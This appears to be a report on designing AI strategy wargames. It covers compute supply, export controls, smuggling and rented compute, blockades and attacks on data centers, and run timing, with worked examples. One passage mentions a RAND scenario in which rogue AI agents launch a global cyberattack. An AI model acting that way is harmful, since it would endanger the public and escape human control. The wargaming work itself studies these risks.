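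For a player's compute to double every year in six-month turns, it has to grow by 41% a turn. A player who starts with 100 units and loses 5% to retirement each turn needs deliveries of 46, 66, 93 and 131 units over four turns to reach 400. The baseline's constant deliveries of 40 units bring the total to 230, which would suit a company that is falling behind. Doubling is only a rough guide, because the record for one site isn't the same as the growth of one company.

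Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint. If the trend they found continued, the leading system in 2030 would use two million chips, which might be 1% to 27% of that year's world production. It would also need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also says energy supply and transmission are the core constraints on data centers outside China. Chinese developers mainly lack chips, largely because of American export controls.

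But chips were still scarce everywhere in 2026. NOWnews reports that demand for TSMC's advanced packaging exceeded supply even though the company added a lot of capacity every year. TSMC also sent teams to the United States to check whether cloud companies would have the buildings and electricity for the chips they were ordering, and Wei called the feedback very positive. He had an interest in reassuring the investors who were paying for new factories, so his comment is weak evidence that power was plentiful.

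Both accounts can be right, because power limits what a company can run in one place, while chip production limits what all companies can run together. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to get around the power limit by spreading a training run over several sites. A game can model both limits by capping the megawatts at each site and the total number of chips available to all players each turn.

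The scarcest input can also change during play. TSMC expects new factories to reach volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, with more in 2028. A game that starts in early 2027 could begin with too few chips and raise the supply as these factories open. Players who bid for chips in the first few turns without securing any power would then be unable to run them.

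## How are export controls and smuggling represented?

Governments use export controls to create a shortage for particular buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so most games about the two countries need a rule for what the control takes away and how the Chinese player can respond.

### Five ways to write the rule

The simplest export control reduces the number of chips a player receives each turn. A designer can also cap chip quality, require a license for each purchase, raise the price, or ban chipmaking machines.

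| Rule | When it bites | Who bears the cost | Likely response | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower inflow | When deliveries fall | The buyer, and the seller who loses revenue | Stockpiling, smuggling, renting abroad | Officials can stop shipments |
| Quality ceiling | When better chips appear | The buyer's training runs | Buying more chips just below the limit | One measure captures what a chip can do |
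| License roll | At every request | Buyers who need to plan | Asking early, bargaining | Officials' decisions are hard to predict |
| Higher price | At the next purchase | The buyer, or a seller who cuts its price | State subsidies, more efficient methods | The buyer is short of money |
| Ban on chipmaking tools | After several turns | Domestic chipmakers and foreign toolmakers | Working existing machines harder | Production can't grow without foreign tools |

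If a game represents export controls as a lower inflow of chips, the player's existing chips keep working. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took the same approach in its May 2026 guidance. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using restricted chips, at least until further notice.

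Advance warning weakens this kind of control. Suppose a player imports 50 units a turn and a control will cut that to 10. If the player learns of the control one turn early and can double its order, the extra 50 units cover the shortfall of 40 units a turn for a turn and a quarter.

When export rules cap chip quality, designers can make chips that fall just under the cap. The October 2022 rules were based partly on the speed of connections between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections than its H100 but matched it in arithmetic. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and about 121,000 of the weaker A800 before BIS restricted both in October 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* BIS then began using performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger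 Yard* (2023) explains.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but a very fast memory connection. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. A cap on arithmetic power can therefore slow a player's training while barely affecting deployment. A designer could represent this by counting such a chip as 0.15 units for training and one unit for serving customers.

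A license roll makes the supply of chips uncertain. A player that requests 30 units a turn and needs a 5 or a 6 on a die receives 10 a turn on average, the same as under a quota of 10. But it has a 20% chance of receiving nothing for four turns in a row, which makes it risky to build a data center before the chips arrive.

Real licenses depend more on conditions and bargaining than on luck. For the H200, BIS (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough of the chips, that the sale won't divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes how, in June 2025, China agreed to license exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, while the United States allowed licensed H20 sales. Letting the American player trade licenses for something they want would be more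 realistic than a die roll.

A rule that raises the price of chips is easy to calculate. A player with 60 to spend buys 60 units at a price of 1, but only 48 if the American government adds a 25% fee, and the government collects 12. In December 2025, President Trump announced a fee of that size on H200 sales, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Whether a fee slows the buyer depends on how much money it has. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, but a state that wants the chips badly enough can cover the extra cost.

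A ban on chipmaking tools does little at first. Suppose a country makes 10 units of compute a turn and could raise that by 5 each turn with imported machines. In the first turn it makes 10 units with or without a ban, but over six turns it makes 60 with a ban and 135 without one.

Machines already in the country also weaken a ban. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimate that China has several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on wafers. These machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end processors in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres therefore want to restrict repairs as well as sales. If poor maintenance cut the example country's output by 10% each turn, its six-turn total would fall from 60 units to 47.

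A ban can also target a single scarce input. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the controls that BIS added in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. The Russian technology outlet ServerNews (2026) reports that Epoch AI considers the shortage of this memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese output.

### Smuggling

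Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a player who could buy 60 chips at that price would get 30 to 40 smuggled ones. A game also needs a chance that smugglers get caught, which designers can choose from the range in Epoch AI's work.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The estimate combines two methods. One counts chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central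 guess is 25%, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Even this wide range may be too low. Epoch AI counted about $1.7 billion of missing chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Wall Street Journal later put Megaspeed's shipments to China at about $12 billion, according to La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026). At the same price per unit of computing power, that would be about 780,000 H100-equivalents from one company, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling. The allegation is still under investigation.

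Detection doesn't always stop a delivery. Suppose a smuggler brings in 10 units a turn and has a 25% chance each turn of exposure, which closes the route for good. If investigators discover shipments only after they arrive, the route delivers 40 units on average. If they seize the exposed shipment, the route delivers an average of 30. Doubling the chance of exposure to 50% cuts these averages to 20 and 10.

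An American player might pay for that improvement by hiring inspectors. The United States had only eight regional export-control officers worldwide in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Inspections can fail. Prosecutors say one company showed an officer dummy servers fitted with stickers from the real ones, which had gone to China.

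### Renting, saving and copying

A Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without owning them or bringing them into China. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A game that records only owned hardware leaves out this compute.

Estimates of how much compute China rents vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors stricter controls, put rented compute at 24% of China's total in 2026 and smuggled chips at 22%. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at more than a third in April 2026, but at about a fifth in November, using a new model. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. King's *How much US compute is China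 renting from the cloud?* (2026) suggests that renting could raise China's compute by more than 60%, in which case rented compute would be at least 38% of the total.

Players can also get more from the chips they have. Chinese developers have focused on efficient computation partly because of the restrictions, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). Another method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of using it to extract American capabilities, though several Chinese labs dispute such claims.

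Efficiency and copying need different rules because a published efficient method can help every player, while copying helps only a player who is behind. A designer could let a follower gain capability with fewer resources, up to one step below the leader's best model. The leader could then restrict access to its model, but it would lose customers by doing so.

### An 80% cut that shrinks to 23%

In an invented example, a country imports 50 units of compute a turn and makes 10 at home. An export control cuts legal imports by 80%, to 10. Smugglers then bring in 12 units a turn, companies rent another 10 abroad, and subsidies raise domestic output to 14.

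| What the count includes | New units before | New units after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| Adding domestic output at its old level | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 60 | 32 | 47% |
| Adding rented compute | 60 | 42 | 30% |
| Adding the increase in domestic output | 60 | 46 | 23% |

The control takes even longer to affect the country's total compute. If the country starts with 100 units and retires 5% each turn, it has 141 units after one turn, 9% fewer than the 155 it would have without the control. After four turns it has 252 instead of 304, which is 17% fewer. Without smuggling, renting or extra domestic output, the control would leave it with 156 after four turns.

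Rented compute is the easiest part to cut off, because a ban on renting would remove all of it at once. After four turns it accounts for about 37 of the 252 units, assuming it retires at the same rate. Imprisoning every smuggler would not stop the chips already smuggled in from running.

A 30% gain in efficiency would bring the 46 new units back to the equivalent of 60. But if domestic chips count for only half as much in training, the cut for training is 29%.

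The control can still widen a rival's lead. Suppose suppliers outside China make 250 units a turn, and American labs normally buy 200 of them while China buys the rest. After the control, China gets 32 by buying, smuggling or renting, which leaves 218 for the Americans. The American inflow rises from 3.3 times China's to 4.7 times. If suppliers cut production instead of selling the denied chips to American labs, the ratio would rise only to 4.3. A designer who wants to know whether a control works therefore has to decide whether the denied chips go to other buyers.

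### The CNAS chip game

*When the Chips Are Down*, by Becca Wasser, Martijn Rasser and Hannah Kelley, is a report on a semiconductor strategy game from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS published it in January 2022, eight months before the first sweeping chip controls. In the game, teams representing the United States, China and Taiwan faced a disruption that caused a global shortage of the most advanced chips (CNAS, 2022). CNAS used the game to examine how China could influence Taiwan's chip industry and how the United States and Taiwan could respond.

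The game began with the sudden failure of three Taiwanese chip factories, possibly caused by a Chinese cyberattack, according to bdnews24's *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022). Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* reported that the disruption lasted two months. Players chose from a list of actions, and the Chinese team used military power only alongside other tools or as a distraction from its long-term strategy.

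The American team expected Taiwan to go along with its plans, but Taiwan's team resisted a proposal to bring Taiwanese engineers to the United States for safety because it feared a brain drain. Talks about sharing technology and building advanced factories abroad also failed and strained relations. Wasser said in an article republished by CNAS that whatever the United States tried by itself "really fell flat". The report recommended working with several countries to make the supply chain more resilient.

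The game was about access to Taiwan's chips, so it doesn't directly test controls on sales to China. Its finding about allies still applies, because Taiwan makes the chips and the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If allied companies supply 40% of a country's chipmaking tools, an American ban removes at most 60%, and less if the allies sell more to fill the gap. A rule that lets the American player impose a control alone is realistic only if every supplier obeys.

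The evidence comes from one game, whose scenario made chips the center of the crisis. The Global Taiwan Institute's review *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) credited the report with showing Taiwan's importance to the supply chain but disputed how much chips matter in the wider conflict.

Games devoted to chip controls seem to be rare. CNAS ran two tabletop exercises on economic coercion for another report later in 2022. Wilse-Samson's *Appendix A* contains ten classroom exercises, each 60 to 90 minutes long, on economic pressure between states, including one on a Taiwan Strait crisis.

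### A two-year stockpile in Contrary Sim

In Contrary Research's briefing for the China team, the country's best chips are two generations behind TSMC's, and its stockpile will run out in about two years. If each round covers about six months, the stockpile would run out after the fourth of six rounds. But the game's dates cover only two years, so the stockpile might last until the end. The AI game master has to decide which timeline applies, and that decision affects how urgent the shortage is for the China team.

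The game also needs a rule for what happens when a player's chip stockpile runs out. Installed chips aren't used up by running them, so a stockpile is useful mainly for growth and replacements. A player with 160 spare units who installs 40 a turn can keep growing for four turns. After that, its total shrinks only as old chips retire. A game master that treats an empty stockpile as a collapse makes export controls look far stronger than they are.

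The China team starts with 35 points for "compute parity" and 55 for "strategic autonomy". Parity depends on chip production, efficient algorithms and theft of model weights (a trained model's parameters). Imports aren't among the listed factors, although the briefing describes China as dependent on them. Autonomy rises as China builds its own chip factories, and at 80 points China is "sanction-proof". An export control could therefore lower parity but raise autonomy by prompting investment in those factories. If each score changes by 8 points and the final ranking weighs both equally, China is no worse off.

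A sample action in the rules imposes emergency controls on all chips above 50 TFLOPS, or 5 × 10¹³ operations per second. The chip in the earlier cluster example is 20 times as fast, so this limit would be close to a complete ban on AI chips. Players who write such an action may think they are setting a moderate one.

### The real controls, 2022 to 2026

American policy has used all five kinds of rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* gives most of the dates in this table:

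| Date | Measure | Closest game rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Quality ceiling, tool ban |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, covering more countries and overseas companies with headquarters in China | Lower ceiling |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Ban on one input |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, with licenses required worldwide | License odds that vary by country |
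| April to July 2025 | License requirement for the H20, later eased | License roll |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales case by case, with a 25% fee | License roll, higher price |
| May 2026 | Confirmation that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries need licenses | Closing a leak |
| November 2026 | Licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies and for exports to five more countries | Limits on renting and smuggling |

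The diffusion rule would have sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration abandoned it 48 hours before it was due to take effect, according to Kharon. This left some doubt about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia still needed licenses. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that a requirement from November 2023 had remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Non-Chinese companies in Singapore could still buy chips without a license and rent them to Chinese customers.

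US permission to export the H200 does not guarantee that the chips will reach China. The Institute for Progress estimated that the new policy could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture in 2026. Reuters reports that Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. But Chinese officials told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

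Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, or about 80,000 chips at the earlier illustrative price of $30,000 each. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reported that the company stopped these shipments in November without explaining why. A game that uses only a license roll to decide whether a sale goes through leaves out the seller and the buyer's own government, either of which can also block it.

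The November 2026 rule covers chips that have already left the United States. Exporters need a license if they know that a foreign data center will give a Chinese company access to computing power above a certain threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). ChinaTalk puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centers together, so a company can't stay under the threshold just by spreading one large training run over many small sites. Existing providers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule. According to ChinaTalk, it doesn't yet cover data centers inside the United States.

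There are early signs that the rule is having an effect. Mint reports that a company linked to Alibaba's data centers abandoned a $49 million land deal in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The Chinese lab Zhipu has allegedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

Enforcement is less certain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on November 23 with Trump's support. ChinaTalk saw his return as a reason to doubt that the Commerce Department would apply the rule strictly, but the department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that same week.

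On November 30, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that specialize in renting out AI compute would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking where chips are. La República reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025, according to Epoch AI. In a game, a location check could raise the chance of exposing smugglers, provided the seller or the government acts on the results.

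### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Supporters of export controls point to how little AI compute China can make itself. Even if Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, had made 800,000 chips in 2025 and made four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. On these figures, imports, smuggling and renting matter far more to China's compute supply than what its own factories can soon add.

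Critics point to China's move away from Western chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a national effort to make China independent of Western chip technology. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that Huang and his allies argue that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Nvidia's share of that market has fallen below 60%, and Chinese chipmakers have delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so those 1.65 million chips would match at most about 330,000 of Nvidia's.

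The two sides disagree partly about what China would do without controls. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials hoped selling the H200 would slow China's push for chip independence. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* predicts that such sales would do little to slow it. China's behavior in 2025 supports the institute's view, since Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed sales to resume. But earlier controls may have convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, in which case selling more chips now wouldn't change its mind.

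It is also unclear how much a lead in compute matters. 80,000 Hours puts America's compute at about 16 times China's, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. Distillation and rented chips may explain some of why the gap is so small. Large differences in compute could also produce only small differences in capability, which would weaken the case for controls even if no one evaded them.

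A game's length can settle the argument by accident. Suppose a country with no controls imports 50 units of compute a turn and makes 10, and does not expand its own production. Under a control it imports only 10, but its domestic output grows by 30% a turn. Leaving out smuggling and renting, the control reduces the country's new compute for seven turns. In turn 8 domestic output reaches 63 units, and the country adds more compute than it would have without the control. Its cumulative total passes the no-control total in turn 11.

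Players would conclude that the control worked if the game lasted six turns, and that it backfired if the game lasted twelve. If domestic output grows by only 10% a turn, the control keeps reducing new compute until turn 18. A facilitator who doesn't want to favor either outcome could draw the growth rate at random before play and keep it secret, so that the American player has to impose or lift controls without knowing how quickly China can replace what it loses.

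## How are blockades, attacks and sudden shortages represented?

Governments usually announce export controls in advance, but a war, an earthquake or a cyberattack can cut a player's compute within a single turn. A game needs one rule for what triggers such a shock and another for what the player loses.

### Events and actions

A facilitator can introduce a shock by rolling a die, drawing an event card or following a script. RAND has a card game about climate change in South Asia with 31 event cards, each describing a hazard such as a devastating blackout. Players draw one card for each year of game time. An AI strategy game could have cards for an earthquake near a chip factory or a power grid failure.

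Dice and cards produce slightly different risks. If a blockade starts whenever the facilitator rolls a 1 on a six-sided die, a six-turn game has a 67% chance of at least one blockade. A deck of 12 cards with two blockade cards has the same one-in-six chance on the first draw, but a 77% chance over six draws, because the harmless cards don't go back into the deck. Players who count cards can also work out that a blockade is becoming more likely.

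Games can script an attack instead of leaving it to chance. In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, described by Predd and colleagues, China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, and participants first have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times with different participants, and their responses are easier to compare because they all faced the same shock. But researchers can't learn from a scripted attack whether any player would have chosen to attack.

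When a player causes a shock, the attacker has to spend resources on it and expect retaliation, and the target can try to deter it. None of this applies to shocks that no player causes, such as an earthquake. Some shocks are started by a player and then escalated by the facilitator. In the Intelligence Rising session where China later attacked Alphabet, China's player put military pressure on Taiwan. The facilitator then decided that American and Chinese ships had sunk each other, which ended talks about AI for that round.

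### Lost deliveries and lost chips

A blockade stops future deliveries, while an attack on a data center destroys compute that a player already has. This table applies both to the baseline player, who starts with 100 units, retires 5% each turn and normally receives 40:

| Event | After one turn | After two turns | After three turns | After four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 135 | 168 | 200 | 230 |
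| Blockade cuts arrivals to 10 for two turns | 105 | 110 | 144 | 177 |
| Same blockade, but the 60 missing units arrive in the third turn | 105 | 110 | 204 | 234 |
| Attack destroys 30% of the first turn's total | 95 | 130 | 163 | 195 |
| Power failure idles 30% of the compute in the first turn | 95 | 168 | 200 | 230 |

The blockade slows the player but doesn't stop it, because the installed chips keep working. Even if the blockade never ended, the player's compute would rise slowly towards 200 units. If no chips arrived at all, the player would still have 90 units after two turns and would take more than 13 turns to lose half of its compute.

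The attack does more damage at first, but the two-turn blockade sets the player back further in the long run, by about 1.7 turns compared with 1.2 for the attack. A one-turn blockade would cause a delay of 0.9 turns.

Facilitators also need to decide whether a blockade delays chips or prevents suppliers from making them. If the chips are only delayed, the player catches up as soon as they arrive, provided it has enough power to run them. It ends up slightly ahead in the table because fewer of the late chips have retired. The power failure does no lasting damage either.

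A supply cut hurts a fast-growing lab most, because more of its compute for the next few turns has yet to arrive. Suppose the blockade cuts everyone's deliveries by three-quarters. After two turns, the baseline player has 35% less compute than it would have had. Among labs that also start with 100 units, one that normally receives 10 a turn has 13% less, and one that normally receives 80 has 48% less. An attack on existing compute hurts a slow-growing lab for longer. If it destroys 30% of each lab's compute in the first turn, the lab receiving 10 units a turn is still 23% short after four turns, while the baseline player is 15% short.

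Destroying installed compute also makes new deliveries more valuable. In one session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, missile strikes on data centers removed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. For example, if the world has 1,000 units of compute and Taiwan makes 40 a month, a month of its output adds 4% to the total. After an attack destroys 600 units, the same output adds 10%.

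### Taiwan in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that supply disruptions slowed AI development but also caused instability. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan.

This finding is tentative, partly because many participants worked in AI and may have been unusually inclined to think about chips. It also means compute was not the leading factor in most of those games, which fits the Global Taiwan Institute's view that chips are secondary.

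Export controls can make a blockade more attractive to China's player. In the earlier example, American labs add 218 units of compute a turn after the control and China adds 46, of which it makes 14 at home. If a blockade then cuts each side's supply from outside China by four-fifths, the American labs add 44 units a turn and China adds 20. The American advantage in new compute shrinks from 4.7:1 to about 2:1.

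A blockade of Taiwan leaves China with less compute, but a player who cares only about narrowing the gap with rivals may accept that. The game therefore needs to include the other harms to China, such as lost trade and the risk of war. Otherwise, players may conclude that blockading Taiwan is an easy way to catch up.

### Attacking a rival's AI program

Players in Breakwater might attack parts of a rival's AI ecosystem to secure a lead or to keep the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND also wants to find out what makes the competition more or less stable. Its April 2026 paper offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so for now Breakwater is more useful for raising questions than as evidence of how often states would attack.

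In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney examines the argument that such attacks, or the threat of them, would hold back a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction". Delaney divides the argument into three steps. He estimates about a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%.

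These are one researcher's judgments, but designers can compare their own rules with the six-month threshold. The attack in the table sets the player's compute back by about seven months if each turn lasts six months, but only about three and a half months if each turn lasts three. The delay to research could be shorter if the player moves its remaining chips from customers to experiments.

The argument has a weakness that a game can reproduce. If a rival adds compute gradually, there may never be an obvious moment to intervene. The baseline player grows from 135 to 168 to 200 units, and none of these totals is clearly the dangerous one. Delaney replies that gradual escalation can show a rival where the limit is. A designer could represent this with a ladder of actions, each costing more, doing more damage and carrying a greater risk of war than the one below it. An attacker could then start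 with a small step and offer to negotiate.

Players can also protect themselves. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption. Suppose the baseline player gives up 4 of its 40 new units in the first turn to halve the damage from an attack. The player then ends the turn with 111 units instead of 95 if the attack comes, and 131 instead of 135 if it doesn't. Protection leaves the player with more units on average if the chance of an attack is above about 19%.

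### Tokens in Red Kraken

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two US House committees played the American side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played China. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional transport targets, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. Data centers and chip factories weren't among the targets, so the results don't directly show how players would attack or defend compute.

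The token rule would suit these targets too, though. A side wins at a target if it has three more tokens there than its opponent. Suppose the defender spreads 20 tokens evenly over ten targets, two of which are vital. The attacker then needs five tokens to win at each target, so it can take both vital ones with ten. If the defender instead puts ten tokens on each vital target, the attacker needs 26 to take both. An attacker with 20 tokens can't do that, but it can take six of the undefended targets with 18.

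The American players spread their defenses widely in the first move, and the AI agent concentrated on West Coast ports. It later turned to logistics software the Americans had left undefended. According to CSIS, every defensive choice revealed the American team's priorities to the attacker. In an AI strategy game, a lab that visibly protects its data centers might likewise draw attacks towards its power supply or chip deliveries.

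The port disruptions lasted roughly three to five days. In a game with three-month turns, five days without deliveries would reduce the baseline player's 40 new units by about 2, which hardly justifies a rule. The same delay can matter a great deal in a military crisis, so facilitators may need shorter turns once one begins.

CSIS ran only one exercise. It also recommends that Congress fund more games with AI agents, so it has an interest in presenting the agent as effective. The agent's focus on ports may also reflect the past operations it learned from.

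### Good news

A favorable shock can make the chips that players already have more productive. Suppose a new method gets 30% more from every chip, starting in the first turn. The baseline player would gain the equivalent of about 41 extra units after one turn and 69 after four, because the method also improves each new chip that arrives. By contrast, a surprise delivery of 40 units in the first turn would shrink to 34 by the fourth as some of the chips are retired. The new method would also make up for the two-turn blockade by the fourth turn, since 177 units with the method would be equivalent to 230 without it.

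If everyone learns the method, the ratio between two labs stays the same, but the smaller one may be able to attempt projects that were out of reach. A lab with 100 units could now attempt a project that needs 120, which a lab with 200 could already attempt.

New technology can also make old chips less valuable. A participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise pointed out that a far more efficient kind of AI could have much the same effect as the missile strikes if it needed a new type of processor. Suppose one lab has 400 units of compute, another has 100, and each receives 40 chips in the next turn. The larger lab would normally end up with 3.1 times as much compute as the smaller one. If the new chips do five times as much work as the old ones, it would have only twice as much. A lab that had spent all its money on old chips just before the discovery would have done better to wait.

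### Hoarding and warning time

Frequent supply shocks give players a reason to hoard. Suppose a lab has no powered space for another chip until next turn. It can buy the chip now for 1 and lose 0.2 of its value while it sits idle, or wait and pay 1 in normal times but 2.5 during a shortage. Buying early is better if the chance of a shortage next turn is above 13%. A rule that causes a shortage on a roll of 1 therefore encourages hoarding with a six-sided die (a 17% chance) but not with a ten-sided die (10%).

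If suppliers can't make more chips, hoarding may also cause the shortage that players fear, because other labs can't use the chips that one lab keeps in storage.

Warning time helps players only if it is longer than the lead time. Suppose the baseline player learns one turn in advance about a two-turn blockade and doubles its order. If chips arrive within a turn, it has 177 units when the blockade ends, compared with 141 without the warning and 200 without the blockade. If the lead time is three turns, the blockade would hold up the extra chips.

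It also matters who receives the warning, because a facilitator who warns one team privately can give it more compute at the others' expense. In the earlier auction for 60 units, the labs' bids set the price at 2.5. If all three labs hear about a blockade and double their bids, the price rises to 5 and each gets as many chips as before. If only Lab A hears about it and doubles its bid, Lab A gets 45 units instead of 36, and the other two get fewer.

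### When players have time to negotiate

Warning time has a less straightforward effect on escalation. A player who doesn't know that a rival is about to reach AGI has no reason to attack. A player who finds out at the last moment may attack at once, while one who finds out earlier can try to negotiate first.

Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 10 and the other gains 2. The country that is behind is certain to lose unless it acts. An attack would give both countries an equal chance of winning, but the risk of war lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 3, so attacking is worth 3 on average. An agreement would be worth 6, but there is only a 20% chance that the leader would accept one.

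If the follower has time for only one move, it attacks, because negotiating is worth only 2.8 on average. If it has time for both, it can negotiate first and attack if the talks fail, which is worth 3.6. The extra turn reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 80%. But if the leader can use that turn to protect its data centers, and a later attack would then be worth less than 2.25, the follower does better by attacking immediately. Building protection can therefore provoke an attack, even if the finished protection would deter one.

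In Two Moonshots, RAND's exercise about a Chinese push for AGI, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. According to Predd and colleagues, belief in a first-mover advantage also led to more aggressive responses. Measuring the effect of warning time would require what War on the Rocks calls analytic wargames, which are run many times with controlled variables to test specific hypotheses. Researchers could give some groups one turn's warning and others three, then compare how often they attacked.

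In the seven Societal Warfare games, players struggled to identify who had attacked them and decide on a response quickly enough for it to be useful. A facilitator can reproduce this by revealing the attacker a turn late, so the victim has to choose between waiting and possibly retaliating against the wrong country.

Players can run out of real time as well as time in the story. In the Intelligence Rising session described earlier, the American team had already used both its actions when one of its players realized that Alphabet was researching more than the team had agreed to. The player had two minutes to respond and couldn't think of anything. China then attacked Alphabet, and the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons to weaken China's technology companies and cyber power. The Chinese-led coalition still won because its cyber power was already spread out.

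China's player first considered only anonymous cyberattacks, but used military force after the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone it.

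## When should a training run start, and how long does it occupy the chips?

A lab with chips must still decide when to commit them to a training run. If it waits, it can use better chips and methods, but it finishes later or has less time before its deadline.

### Start now or wait

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), a report for Epoch AI, works out the best start date for a developer with a fixed deadline. It treats better hardware, better methods and bigger budgets as growth in effective compute, the amount of useful training a developer can do per month.

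Suppose effective compute grows at a continuous rate *g*, and a run can use only what exists when it starts. A run that starts at time *S* and ends at time *T* then does an amount of work proportional to

W = e^(gS) × (T − S)

Delaying the start by a short time *dt* improves the chips and methods by a fraction *g* × *dt* and uses up a fraction *dt*/(T − S) of the time left. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the improvement is bigger than the loss. The two are equal when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is 1/g.

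If effective compute triples every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10 per year, and the best run lasts about 11 months. If compute grows fivefold every year, the best run lasts about 7.5 months.

In this illustration, a lab's deadline is 24 months away and effective compute triples every year. A month of training on today's chips and methods counts as 1 unit of work.

| Start | Length of run | Work done by the deadline |
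|---|---|---|
| Now | 24 months | 24.0 |
| Month 6 | 18 months | 31.2 |
| Month 12 | 12 months | 36.0 |
| Month 13.1 | 10.9 months | 36.2 |
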